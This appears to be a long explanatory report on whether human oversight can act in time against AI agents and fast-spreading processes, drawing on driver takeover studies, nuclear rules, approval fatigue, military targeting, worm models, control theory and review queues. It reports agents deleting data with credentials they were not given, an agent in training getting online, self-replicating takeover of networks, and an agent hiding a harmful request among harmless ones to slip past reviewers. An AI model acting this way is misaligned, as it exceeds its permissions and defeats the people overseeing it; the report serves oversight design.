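Nobody could have stepped in during those nine seconds, but the harm window may have been longer. The mismatch and the search for another token came first, and both were detectable. A person or program watching for an agent using a credential nobody gave it would have had somewhat longer to intervene, though perhaps not much. The agent's reasoning speed had little to do with the result, since a person typing the same command would have lost the data just as fast.

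Storage hardware can make such a loss permanent almost immediately. Docker, a company that sells tools for isolating software, describes an agent that ran a deletion command that mistakenly included a developer's home directory. Within seconds, the developer lost years of projects and family photographs. By the time anyone tried to recover the files, the computer's solid-state drive had already cleared the space where they had been stored.

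Attackers appear to be getting faster as well. The Cipher Brief cites the Zero Day Clock, a tracker maintained by a group of security researchers, which measures the average time between the public disclosure of a software flaw and the first known attack that uses it. The average fell below a year in about 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. The tracker's projection is below a minute by 2028, but this is an extrapolation from a short series. The figures also cover human attackers and every kind of tool, so they do not measure the speed of any particular AI system. Still, at these speeds, a company that takes a week to install a security update often leaves attackers enough time to use the flaw.

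Even inside a network, having to find things out slows an attacker down. The Astra models worked entirely with software and still needed hours to take over Zero Energy, because nobody had given them a way in. Constantin describes them forming hypotheses, running experiments and building or repairing their own tools. The PocketOS agent skipped nearly all of that work when it found a token that already had permission to delete everything. Someone judging whether people could stop a system in time should therefore look first at the access it already has or could easily find, and at the worst thing it could do with a single command.

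## How long people take to notice, decide and intervene

People waiting for a light can press a button about a quarter of a second after it comes on. Reflexes like this make up very little of most interventions, though comparisons with machines often start from them. In the invented case of the agent that deleted customer records, the company took 17 minutes to respond, and an engineer with reflexes twice as fast would have shortened that by about an eighth of a second.

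Human intervention involves five events: a sign of trouble appears, someone notices it, they work out what it means, they get authority to act, and their action takes effect. The response time is the sum of the four intervals between these events. An on-call engineer and the driver of a self-steering car may both have to take over from a machine, but their response time is divided quite differently among the intervals.

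| Interval | Engineer and the deleting agent | Driver of an automated car |
|---|---|---|
| From sign to noticing | 1 minute, until the alert goes off | Very short, because the car sounds an alarm |
| From noticing to understanding | 10 minutes, because the engineer suspects a disk | Short, because the alarm has only one meaning |
| From understanding to authority | 4 minutes, waiting for a manager | None |
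| From authority to effect | 2 minutes, to revoke the agent's access | The time to get hands and feet back to the controls |

### Taking back control of a car

Some cars steer and brake by themselves until they reach the limits of what they can handle, then signal the driver to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of such takeovers, with 4,556 participants in total. The studies timed drivers from that signal, or from the event on the road that required a response, until they braked, steered or pressed a button. The average across 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for single conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

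The slowest group had received a 60-second countdown, so its members had no reason to hurry. Drivers generally took longer to respond when they had more time, probably because people with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seats first. They averaged 2.25 seconds in the most urgent scenarios and 3.95 in the least urgent. A measured response time therefore depends partly on how much time people thought they had. A company that times its engineers in a relaxed drill may find them slower than they would be in an emergency.

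Preparation and distraction also made a large difference. Drivers holding a phone or another device took 1.33 seconds longer, and drivers were a second faster at their second takeover than at their first. In a handful of studies, drivers responded about 1.4 seconds faster to a warning by sound or vibration than to a purely visual one. Zhang and colleagues built a statistical model to separate these influences. In a typical urgent scenario, it predicts 1.62 seconds for drivers who have to watch the road while the car drives, and 2.15 seconds for those who don't.

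These averages are probably too favourable. Nearly all the studies used simulators, and most tested the same people under several conditions, which gave them practice. The averages also leave out drivers who never reacted. Crashes depend on the slowest drivers, such as one who has fallen asleep. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and point out that a few drivers usually take far longer than the rest, so a car that allows only for the average will leave them too little time. They also calculate a lower average, 1.14 seconds, from 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers.

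Drivers who respond quickly can also respond badly. In several of the studies that Zhang and colleagues cite, drivers under time pressure braked or swerved dangerously hard. One earlier review judged ten seconds to be adequate, nearly four times the average takeover time. But extra time stops helping at some point because, according to Liang and colleagues, drivers may treat a very early request to take over as a false alarm and ignore it.

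So drivers need several seconds even when the car has detected the problem, they know from the alarm what to do, they don't need permission and the brake is within reach. Few people who supervise AI agents have all these advantages.

### The nuclear industry's thirty minutes

Reactor operators have the harder job of diagnosing faults. A power reactor can develop many different faults, some difficult to tell apart, and an operator who misdiagnoses one may make things worse. Nuclear regulators therefore limit how much a plant's designers may rely on human action in the first minutes of a fault.

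Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets out its rule in *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for its inspectors. If a fault needs a response within about 30 minutes, safety systems should start automatically and work without human help. Designers must show that the plant would stay safe for roughly that long if nobody touched it. After that, they may count on operators in the safety analysis if they also show that operators have enough time to detect and diagnose the fault, plan a response and carry it out. ONR also wants designs that let operators start a safety system but prevent them from cancelling one that is acting correctly.

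ONR counts the half hour from when the operators receive an indication of the fault. The association of Western European nuclear regulators counts it from when the fault begins, which is stricter because any delay in noticing uses up part of the operators' time. In the passage that ONR quotes, the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Deterministic Safety Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* suggests a minimum of 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant.

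The nuclear figure of thirty minutes is about 660 times the average driver's takeover time, but it is a deliberately cautious assumption for one type of safety analysis, not an average of measured operator times. In other types of analysis, ONR accepts a best estimate of how long the operators would need. Operators can act sooner than thirty minutes, and a design may depend on their doing so if its owners justify this. The European regulators then expect clear written procedures and regular practice in a full simulator. Owners of simpler facilities, where few things can go wrong, may argue that the rule shouldn't apply to them.

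An engineer responding to an AI agent is usually more like the reactor operator than the driver, because an alert about missing records has many possible explanations. Under the nuclear rule, the invented company should never have relied on a person to save its data within nine minutes. But the engineer has an advantage over the reactor operator, because pausing an agent that tidies files does little damage even if the agent didn't cause the problem. The engineer can therefore pause it first and finish the diagnosis afterwards. Pausing first would be riskier with an AI system running a hospital ward or balancing a power grid.

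### Delays inside an organisation

The person who notices a problem often lacks the knowledge, access or permission to stop it. Handing it to someone else takes time, because that person has to become available and then understand the situation from the beginning. The IAEA's extra half hour for work outside the control room allows for this kind of delay. An engineer who has to ask another team or a cloud provider to revoke an agent's access faces a similar one.

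Noticing a problem may take up only a small part of the response, as in the OpenAI incident of 20 September 2026, when an agent in training got online. Someone acknowledged the alert promptly, although it was a Sunday, but the whole response took about 2 hours and 40 minutes. An instant alarm would have shortened it by less than a tenth. Staff may at first have believed that the automatic stop had worked.

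In the same company's July incident, a week reportedly passed before anyone noticed. A company that measures only how quickly its staff answer alerts would miss this kind of delay, because there is no alert.

### Pausing, taking over and adjusting

How much a person has to understand before acting also depends on what kinds of intervention the system allows. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, sorts interventions by the mental effort they require. His main example is a car that parks itself:

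- A driver who sees a group of small children coming can stop the car and let it resume once they have passed.
- A driver who sees that the car will roll over the soil around a tree can take the wheel and park by hand.
- The driver can also leave the car in control but change a setting, so that it turns back at a greater distance from the tree.

Stopping the car requires the driver only to see that something may be wrong. Parking by hand requires the skill to do the car's job, and changing a setting requires some idea of how the car makes decisions. Herrmann applies the same scheme to systems that decide separate cases. A plant manager whose software recommends replacing a pump can reject the recommendation, modify it, or raise the level of pressure fluctuation at which the software reports a fault.

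Herrmann distinguishes all of these from an emergency stop, which ends the process. After an intervention in his sense, the automated system takes over again. This difference probably affects how quickly people act. People hesitate to end a job that has been running for six hours, and they may want a manager's approval first. A pause that loses no work is easier to order on suspicion alone.

*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) recorded how people intervene when free to do so. Twenty volunteers each carried out 20 tasks, such as finding a flight within a budget, with an agent that operated a web browser. They could pause the agent, act in its place and hand the task back. The ten tasks that everyone did took an average of 8.7 steps each, of which the person performed 1.6.

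People intervened when the agent clicked the wrong thing, repeated the same steps, ignored a condition such as a price limit, or got stuck on a complicated page. One group hardly ever intervened, another did so often, a third made brief corrections and returned control, and a fourth stepped in late and finished the task themselves.

The experiment shows that ordinary users can supervise an agent well enough to correct it, at least under easy conditions. The agent took about 13 seconds per step, most of its mistakes were visible on the screen, and a typical task took two minutes. The volunteers had also chosen half of the tasks themselves. Supervision is much harder for someone in the fifth hour of watching an agent do routine work for an employer.

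### How supervision wears people down

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. The more a machine does by itself, the less its operators practise the work and follow what is going on, so they are least prepared when the machine fails and they have to step in. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this to AI agents, arguing that supervising an agent gradually damages the abilities that supervision requires, and that current agents' design makes the damage worse.

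A supervisor's attention is usually the first thing to fail. Watching a system that almost never needs help is tiring even for someone who isn't sleepy, and a tired person has less mental capacity to catch up when something happens. An agent also produces far more text than most people can read while it works, including its reasoning, its plans and the results of every tool it uses. A supervisor who has stopped following the agent's work must work out what it has been doing before judging whether to stop it, so the understanding stage takes longer.

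Skill fades more slowly, as people who hand a task to an agent get less practice at it. Newcomers may never learn the task well enough to recognise bad work. According to Mitchell and colleagues, even experts rely on AI too much when a task is slightly outside their expertise, as when an experienced programmer uses an agent to write code in an unfamiliar language.

Supervisors also tend to accept an automated system's suggestions even when the suggestions are wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. A suggestion influences people more if they see it before forming their own view. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study of experienced developers who assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both shortcuts save time, and they presumably work often enough for people to keep using them.

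Requiring a person to approve an agent's actions doesn't remove these problems, because users who face one permission request after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues call this approval fatigue. Suppose an agent asks for permission 200 times a day, and one request in 10,000 would do serious harm. The approver will see a harmful request about once every 50 days, after thousands of harmless ones and with no recent practice in recognising it. If the approver clicks "yes" within half a second, they have authorised the request before understanding it.

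Mitchell and colleagues fear that the problem could reinforce itself. Developers often treat people's approval as a sign that a model did well, and may train later models on it. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, this training may favour agents that write confident, simplified summaries, which are even easier to approve without thinking.

Mitchell and colleagues' position paper reports no new experiment, and some of the evidence it cites is only loosely related to supervising agents. For example, it cites reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with the help of a language model, which is weak evidence about whether a tired engineer would catch a bad deletion. Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that the effects are modest and that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people a page to evaluate, while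 an agent asks them to authorise steps in a plan that is already under way. That difference explains why supervising an agent is harder, but the paper does not establish how often a tired approver lets a harmful action through.

An organisation could measure that itself by planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the supervisor misses, which is one of the remedies they propose. It could also check whether people are spending less time on each review while approving as much as before. Other remedies include enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and asking supervisors to write down their own judgement before they see the agent's. Agents can also send fewer requests by grouping related actions and asking only about decisions that need human judgement.

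### Approving targets in war

In military targeting, a person can be required to approve each decision but have little chance to check it. An officer who has to approve a long list of targets works under quite different conditions from Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who correctly judged a missile warning to be false in 1983. Many people who want human control of weapons have someone like Petrov in mind. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 warned that targeting may outpace human checking.

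*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites a report by the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine that Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system for identifying Hamas targets, early in the Gaza war. They did so despite evidence that the system was wrong as much as 10% of the time. At a 10% error rate, an officer who approved 50 targets without checking them would approve about five wrong ones.

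On the first day of its war with Iran in 2026, the United States struck 1,000 targets with the help of Maven, a command system made by the company Palantir. One was an elementary school in Minab, where the strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children. One person checking all 1,000 targets during those 24 hours would have had about 86 seconds for each. The actual checks may have taken much longer, because several people could have shared the work and planners could have reviewed many targets before the war began.

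More time might not have saved the school, because outdated data in the system probably caused the strike. An officer who spent an hour looking at the same data could have reached the same conclusion as one who spent a minute. To catch such an error, a reviewer needs a second source of information and time to consult it. Palantir has since changed the system to review the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation.

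Deference can also cause trouble when people have time to check. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed one such case for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. In the spring, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an intelligence report circulated internally that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and called the operation off.

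The claim had come from an AI chatbot, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). An analyst at Special Operations Command asked the chatbot about intelligence relating to the ship's manifest, and it combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made the conclusion look like ordinary analysis. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said the episode "almost started a war".

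The story depends on four anonymous sources. Other outlets repeated it, but The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) also relies on CNN, so it isn't independent confirmation. If the account is right, the AI did not act too fast for people to intervene, since officials found the mistake while aircraft were already on the way. People were present at every stage, but those who first acted on the report evidently took it as established. The AI-produced document gave them little reason to ask where the claim came from.

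### What preparation can shorten

Many of these delays result from choices that an organisation can change, so people could often respond much faster than they do now. Getting approval is the easiest stage to shorten, because standing permission to pause any agent removes the wait for a manager. This only works if engineers can use the permission without being punished, because one who gets into trouble for pausing an agent that was working properly will ask first the next time.

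Training and rehearsal mainly shorten the time people take to understand the situation. Drivers were a second faster at their second takeover, and about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, users who had already had to repeat a task because of an error sometimes stopped the agent before it could go wrong again. People also notice problems faster when alarms are loud and specific and night staff are awake.

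Together, these changes would have saved the invented company's records. Even if revoking the agent's access still took two minutes, the company could have done so by 2:04, five minutes before the agent reached the backup.

Those last two minutes depend on the software. Practice cannot make a cloud provider process a request faster, and if the stop command fails, even well-trained staff have to find another way. Rehearsal also helps much less with a fault that nobody has imagined, because people still have to diagnose it from the beginning. It cannot give a reviewer time to read a thousand requests an hour, or reveal an error that the available information does not show.

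People need time to intervene even under ideal conditions. One review recommended giving drivers ten seconds to respond to an alarm, even though they are already at the controls. An agent wiped PocketOS's database in nine seconds, which would barely have given an on-call engineer time to open a laptop.

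## Calculating whether an intervention can arrive in time

An engineer whose laptop is closed clearly cannot stop a deletion that takes nine seconds. Most cases are closer, and some are hard to judge without a calculation. The harm may grow while people respond, a late correction may make things worse, or the person who has to decide may have other decisions waiting. Four simple models deal with these cases. They leave out a great deal, but they are enough to identify the numbers worth measuring and to rule out some arrangements that cannot work.

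### The time budget

As the case of the deleted customer records showed, an intervention works only if *R* < *H*, where *R* is the response time and *H* is the harm window. The model assumes that the harm becomes permanent at a single moment and that the intervention stops the process completely once it takes effect.

Both times vary from one incident to the next, so a company needs to know how often *R* will be shorter than *H*. Averages are a poor guide to this. Suppose a company with a nine-minute harm window runs 20 drills. Eighteen take five minutes, and two take 40 because the engineer on call is asleep with the phone in another room. The average is 8.5 minutes, which is within the window, but at that rate the company will be too late in one incident out of ten and has a 65% chance of losing its records at least once over ten incidents. A company that took 8.8 minutes every time would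 always respond within the window, despite its slower average.

Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003), in *Internet Quarantine*, found a similar problem with defences against computer worms. They simulated 100 outbreaks of the same worm. After four hours it had infected 55% of the vulnerable machines on average, but the 95th percentile, the level that only one outbreak in 20 exceeds, was 80%. They warned that a defence designed for the average case "will fail with regularity", and based the rest of their results on the 95th percentile.

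The harm window varies too, so the useful comparison is between a slow response and a short window. If, for example, 95% of responses take less than 12 minutes and 95% of harm windows last longer than that, people will be too late in at most 10% of incidents, because being late requires either a response of at least 12 minutes or a window of at most 12 minutes. This 10% limit holds even if slow responses and short windows tend to occur together, as they might at night.

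Rare slow responses are hard to measure. A company that responds too late in 14% of incidents would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 20 drills without a late response. Drills held only during office hours would probably miss the worst cases.

### Stopping a process that doubles

Some harms have no single deadline. A worm, for example, does more damage the longer it spreads. If the number of copies doubles every *D* minutes, growing from one copy to *N* takes

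*t* = *D* × log₂ *N*

where log₂ *N* is the number of doublings needed. Ten doublings turn one copy into about a thousand, and twenty into about a million. The model assumes that the doubling time stays constant.

The Slammer worm of January 2003 is the standard example of a fast process. Chen and Robert (2004) report in *Worm Epidemics in High-Speed Networks* that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, and that the worm reached 90% of vulnerable machines, around 75,000 servers, within ten minutes. Code Red, in July 2001, was much slower, with a doubling time that Chen and Robert put at 37 minutes, but it infected more than 359,000 machines within 14 hours.

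Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) give another estimate for Code Red in *How to 0wn the Internet in Your Spare Time*. They fitted a growth curve to the number of probes (attempted connections) that one site received each hour, and found that each infected machine initially infected about 1.8 others an hour. Dividing 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, by that rate gives a doubling time of 23 minutes.

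| Worm | Doubling time | Machines | Doublings | Time by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 8.5 seconds | 75,000 | 16.2 | 2.3 minutes |
| Code Red (Chen and Robert) | 37 minutes | 359,000 | 18.5 | 11.4 hours |
| Code Red (Staniford and colleagues) | 23 minutes | 359,000 | 18.5 | 7.1 hours |

Slammer actually took several times longer than the formula suggests. In one minute of doubling every 8.5 seconds, a single copy becomes only about 130, so the formula assumes that the initial speed lasted much longer than anyone reported. Real growth slows for at least two reasons. One is that more and more probes reach machines that the worm already has. Staniford and colleagues allow for this with the equation

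d*a*/d*t* = *K a* (1 − *a*)

where *a* is the share of vulnerable machines infected so far and *K* is the initial number of new victims per infected machine per hour. With Slammer's doubling time, the equation gives 2.7 minutes to reach 90%, still far below ten. Congestion is the other reason, and it probably explains much of the rest, since Slammer produced so much traffic that its copies had trouble reaching new targets. The 2.3 minutes is therefore a minimum, and a prudent defender would plan for it.

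The available time also depends on when somebody notices. If the first alarm sounds when a worm has infected 1,000 machines, it has already doubled ten times. Slammer would then have needed another 53 seconds to reach 75,000 machines, while Code Red would have needed about five hours at the slower estimate. Code Red would have grown by less than 40% during a 17-minute response, so people had time to act if they noticed early and knew what to do.

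Reducing the number of vulnerable machines helps more than the formula suggests, because a worm that probes at random then takes longer to find each victim. Code Red shut itself off at midnight on 19 July and restarted on 1 August, after owners had repaired many machines. Staniford and colleagues estimate that each infected machine then initially infected 0.7 others an hour, so the number of infected machines doubled in about 59 minutes. At that rate, growing from one machine to 100,000 would have taken over 16 hours, compared with six and a half in July.

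The same arithmetic applies to an AI system that copies itself. If each copy took over one new network every 15.4 hours, the median time in the Zero Energy test, and left one working copy on it, the system would have about a thousand copies after six and a half days. A real model might not be able to do this, because real networks have defenders and a copy needs suitable hardware to run on. An attacker that could run many copies on each captured network would spread much faster.

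### How quickly a worm defence must react

Moore and colleagues asked how quickly the whole internet would have to react to stop a worm. They defined reaction time as the time needed to detect the worm, tell every participant and turn on the blocking. They simulated a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines among 4.3 billion possible addresses. Each infected machine probed ten random addresses a second. They counted a defence as completely effective if, with 95% confidence, it held infections to 1% of the vulnerable machines after 24 hours. They considered a day a fair minimum for specialists to develop and distribute a cure. In the real outbreak, most owners took 16 days to repair their machines.

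They compared two kinds of blocking. Address blacklisting ignores all traffic from each machine known to be infected, and to stop the worm it had to start within 20 minutes of each infection. About one probe in 11,900 finds a vulnerable machine, so at ten probes a second an infected machine needs about 20 minutes to find its first victim. If the other machines block it sooner, each infected machine infects fewer than one other on average, and the outbreak dies out. If blocking takes longer, the worm will eventually infect every vulnerable machine.

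Content filtering blocks any traffic that contains the worm's characteristic code. A single alert then protects against every copy, including those on machines not yet identified, so the defenders had two hours to respond. The doubling formula gives a similar figure. Each machine infected by the simulated worm infected another every 20 minutes, so the number of infected machines doubled about every 14 minutes and would take 2.7 hours to grow from one to 3,600, or 1% of the total. An outbreak that happens to spread faster than average at the start reaches that size sooner.

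Faster worms leave much less time. At 100 probes a second, holding the infection to 10% required blacklisting within three minutes or content filtering within 18 minutes. At 1,000 probes a second, even content filtering had to begin within two minutes. All these figures assume that every machine on the internet takes part.

When Moore and colleagues dropped that assumption, how many networks filtered traffic, and which ones, mattered as much as speed. With a two-hour reaction time and filters around 75% of customer networks, the ordinary Code Red worm still infected more than a quarter of vulnerable machines. Filters at the 40 largest internet providers kept infections below 5%, because so much traffic between other networks passes through those providers.

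Filters at the 100 largest providers could not keep infection below 18% against a worm that sent 100 probes a second, even if they reacted in less than one second. The filters covered 98.9% of the routes between vulnerable machines. If the remaining 1.1% were spread evenly, they would let the worm spread about as fast as one sending 1.1 probes a second on an undefended internet, which is enough for infections to double about 11 times in a day. Reacting faster does not help with routes that the defence does not cover. Similarly, if a company revokes all but one of an agent's credentials, revoking them faster does not stop the agent from using the one that remains.

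Whether there is time to intervene can depend on what people are trying to protect. Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2002), in *Fundamental Limits on Blocking Self-Propagating Code*, suggested that providers who take part in blocking may be able to save themselves even if the rest of the internet fails. In 2001 a single company might have blocked Code Red at its own border in an hour, but nobody could have organised a defence of the whole internet in that time.

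### Holding an unstable process steady

Stopping a process takes only one successful action, but keeping it running near a particular level takes a series of corrections. For example, a company whose AI agents can start helper agents might want about 1,000 helpers at work. If there are too many, they generate extra tasks and start even more helpers, while if there are too few, tasks run out and the number falls further.

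Let *x* be the number of helpers above or below the target, and let *p* be the rate at which this gap grows when nobody intervenes. The operators correct in proportion to the gap, adding or removing helpers at a rate of *k* times *x*. But they act on a reading that is τ minutes old, so

d*x*/d*t* = *p x*(*t*) − *k x*(*t* − τ)

The gap shrinks whenever *k* is greater than *p* if there is no delay, but a delay can make the operators overshoot, like someone steering a boat that responds late to the rudder.

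The longest tolerable delay lies at the borderline where the number swings above and below the target by the same amount every time, neither growing nor dying away. To find it, let *x* = cos(ω*t*), where ω is the speed of the swing. Putting this into the equation and matching the cosine and sine terms gives two conditions:

*k* cos(ωτ) = *p*  and  *k* sin(ωτ) = ω

Dividing the second by the first gives tan(ωτ) = ω/*p*. If θ stands for ωτ, this becomes

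*p*τ = θ / tan θ

For any angle θ between zero and 90 degrees, tan θ is larger than θ (measured in radians), so *p*τ is less than 1. Every choice of *k* therefore reaches its borderline at a delay shorter than 1/*p*. Beyond a delay of 1/*p*, no proportional correction of any strength can hold the process steady. Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025) prove the same result by a different method in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay*.

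Since the doubling time is 0.693/*p*, a delay of 1/*p* is about 1.44 doubling times. The table shows how the limit depends on the strength of the correction. The last column assumes that the gap doubles every ten minutes.

| Strength of correction | Longest tolerable delay, in doubling times | In minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 × *p* | 1.35 | 13.5 |
| 1.5 × *p* | 1.09 | 10.9 |
| 2 × *p* | 0.87 | 8.7 |
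| 5 × *p* | 0.40 | 4.0 |
| 10 × *p* | 0.21 | 2.1 |

Strong corrections need fresh information, so operators who react harder because things are going badly can cause the failure they are trying to prevent. In an exercise from the lecture notes *Delay and delay margin*, making a correction ten times as strong cuts the tolerable delay from about 3.5 seconds to 0.3. But weak corrections are slow. With a strength of 1.1 × *p*, the operators in the example would need 100 minutes to halve the gap, even with no delay.

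A better controller can use not only the latest reading but also how fast the gap is changing, or the corrections it has already made. Middleton and Miller (2007), in *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants*, proved that this helps a linear time-invariant (LTI) controller only up to a point. Such a controller calculates each correction as a weighted combination of past readings and corrections, with fixed weights. For a process with one real unstable mode, meaning one way of running off steadily in a single direction, the limit on the delay is 2/*p*, or about 2.9 doubling times. In the example, that is 29 minutes.

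*Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation* (Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist, 2018) confirms that the limit is exact when there is one such mode and nothing else makes control harder. The limit is lower if a correction at first moves the process the wrong way, as might happen if agents that lost a helper briefly started two replacements. The exact limit is harder to find with several unstable modes. *An analytic interpolation approach to stability margins with emphasis on time delay* (Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist, 2019) still called the general problem unsolved.

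The 2/*p* limit applies only to a single controller that must work for every delay from zero up to the limit, because the actual delay is not known in advance. Middleton and Miller note that a controller whose rule changes over time can tolerate a delay of any bounded length. If the delay is known, a controller can also predict where the process will be when the correction arrives and respond to that prediction.

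Prediction requires accurate knowledge, however. Over a delay of five doubling times, any error in the starting estimate grows 32-fold. In *An LMI Condition for the Robustness of Constant-Delay Linear Predictor Feedback*, Lhachemi, Prieur and Shorten (2019) found that control remains stable if the delay is close enough to its expected value. They quote an earlier guarantee that can be applied to the helper agents. With a correction strength of 2 × *p*, a doubling time of ten minutes and an expected delay of 50 minutes, it covers delay errors of up to about seven seconds. The guarantee is conservative, so the true tolerance may be somewhat larger, but few companies could predict to within seconds how long an engineer will take to respond.

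Experiments on balancing suggest that delay limits people in much the same way. A short stick falls faster than a long one, so it has a larger *p*. If people can tolerate only a delay proportional to 1/*p*, the length of the shortest stick they can balance should increase with the square of their delay. In *Virtual stick balancing*, 27 people balanced sticks on a screen while the experimenters added delays. This relationship fitted the results well for 21 of them.

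*Intermittent Feedback-Control Strategy for Stabilizing Inverted Pendulum on Manually Controlled Cart* gives a maximum delay of 0.226 seconds for a half-metre pendulum when the correction depends on its angle and speed. This is about 1.4/*p*, between the limits for simple correction and for the best fixed linear rule. Estimates of people's delay in such tasks range from 0.08 to 0.22 seconds, so at the longest estimate they would have only 0.006 seconds to spare.

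*Inferring control objectives in a virtual balancing task in humans and monkeys* (Sadeghi, Sharif Razavian and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment that most closely matches the equation. People moved a hand to keep a cursor on the screen for six seconds. The cursor drifted away from the centre, and it moved faster the further it got. As the experimenters raised the growth rate, participants responded sooner and more precisely, but they still failed more often.

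None of these experiments involved supervising software, and an operations team does not correct as smoothly as a hand does. The equation also applies only near the target, since a company cannot remove more helpers than it has. Still, based on the calculation, a team whose readings are 40 minutes old should probably pause the helper agents and restart them from a known state, because repeated small adjustments based on such late information are likely to make the swings larger.

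### Review queues

The fourth model applies when people have to judge many actions one after another. If an agent needs approval before each action, the requests form a queue. If the agent may continue while requests wait, the time in the queue adds to the response time, so a harmful action may be complete before anybody looks at it.

Assume that one reviewer handles requests in the order they arrive and takes a mean time of *s* per review. Assume also that a new request is equally likely to arrive at any moment, and that a review in progress is equally likely to end at any moment, however long it has already lasted. The *load* is the share of time the reviewer is busy, which equals the arrival rate multiplied by *s*.

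The mean delay *W*, from a request's arrival to the decision, follows in three steps:

1. A new request finds *L* others ahead of it on average. Each of these takes *s*, and so does the new one, so *W* = (*L* + 1) × *s*.
2. The average number in the system equals the arrival rate multiplied by *W*. If ten requests arrive per hour and each stays for half an hour, there are five at any given time.
3. Putting the second statement into the first gives *W* = *s* + load × *W*, and therefore *W* = *s* / (1 − load).

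If a review takes five minutes, one reviewer can handle at most 12 requests an hour. At ten requests an hour, the load is 83% and the mean delay is 30 minutes. Increasing the requests by 15%, to 11.5 an hour, raises the load to 96% and quadruples the mean delay to two hours.

| Requests per hour | Load | Mean delay | Delay that one request in 20 exceeds | Mean delay with two reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
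| 6 | 50% | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 5.3 minutes |
| 10 | 83% | 30 minutes | 1.5 hours | 6.1 minutes |
| 11 | 92% | 1 hour | 3 hours | 6.3 minutes |
| 11.5 | 96% | 2 hours | 6 hours | 6.5 minutes |

The delay is so long because random arrivals sometimes bunch together, and a reviewer who is nearly always busy has little time to catch up. A manager who saw this reviewer idle for ten minutes in every hour might conclude that the company could send more work, even though requests already waited half an hour on average.

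Adding a second reviewer to the same queue greatly reduces the mean delay. If each reviewer is busy for a share *b* of the time, the mean delay is *s* / (1 − *b*²), or 6.5 minutes at 11.5 requests an hour. Faster reviews help about as much. At the same request rate, a single reviewer who spent 2.5 minutes on each request would have a mean delay of under five minutes. This helps explain why overworked reviewers start approving requests without reading them properly. Doing so shortens the queue, and the model does not show that the reviews have become worthless.

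Sorting requests by urgency is cheaper than hiring. If one of the ten hourly requests is urgent and the reviewer always takes urgent ones next, urgent requests get a decision after 9.5 minutes on average. The others wait about two minutes longer than before. This works only if somebody or something can recognise an urgent request before the review.

The formula describes a long-run average, so it is little help in predicting the delay after a sudden burst. If an agent sends 100 extra requests at once to a reviewer who already gets ten an hour and can handle twelve, the reviewer can reduce the backlog by only two an hour and needs about 50 hours to clear it. Reviewers also get tired, go home and stop to discuss difficult cases, which makes the delay longer.

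### Opponents who adapt

All four models assume that the process does not adapt to what people do. This is reasonable for a plain malfunction but not for an attacker, and past worms have adapted in several ways. Chen and Robert describe Sasser, a worm whose release in April 2004 was timed for a weekend, when security staff had gone home. It infected more than a million computers within a few days. An attacker who chooses the timing can make people usually respond as slowly as they otherwise would only one time in 20.

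An attacker can also change the growth curve. Staniford and colleagues described a worm that would carry a complete list of vulnerable machines, so it wouldn't have to search for them. They thought it could infect nearly all of them within tens of seconds, too quickly for any human response. They also described a worm that spreads slowly and hides in ordinary traffic. This gives defenders much more time in principle, but they may not notice the worm until most of that time has passed, so delaying detection can help an attacker as much as moving faster.

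Changing form defeats some defences more directly. Content filtering would have allowed defenders two hours to respond to Code Red, six times as long as blacklisting, because every copy of the worm contained the same recognisable code. Moore and colleagues point out that a worm that kept rewriting itself could in the extreme require a new filter for each infected machine. Defenders would then have only the 20 minutes that blacklisting allowed.

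The control and queueing models also have weak points. A predictor that depends on a known delay fails if an opponent can make that delay unpredictable, for example by triggering other alarms. A review queue is even easier to disrupt. An agent that wanted to hide one harmful request could submit it behind a hundred harmless ones, and it would only need to know that reviewers take requests in order.

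### Which inputs matter most

The most useful figure in the time budget is usually the slow end of the response time, which a company can get from old incidents and unannounced night drills. Cutting a minute from typical responses doesn't change the outcome of incidents the company would already have handled in time.

For a spreading process, the doubling time matters far more than the final number of copies. Ten times as many vulnerable machines would add only 28 seconds to Slammer's 2.3 minutes if the doubling time stayed the same, whereas halving the doubling time would halve the total time. The two estimates of Code Red's doubling time differ by a factor of 1.6, so the total times do too, and the longer estimate adds several hours to a total of about one working day. When estimates differ, planning with the shorter one is safer.

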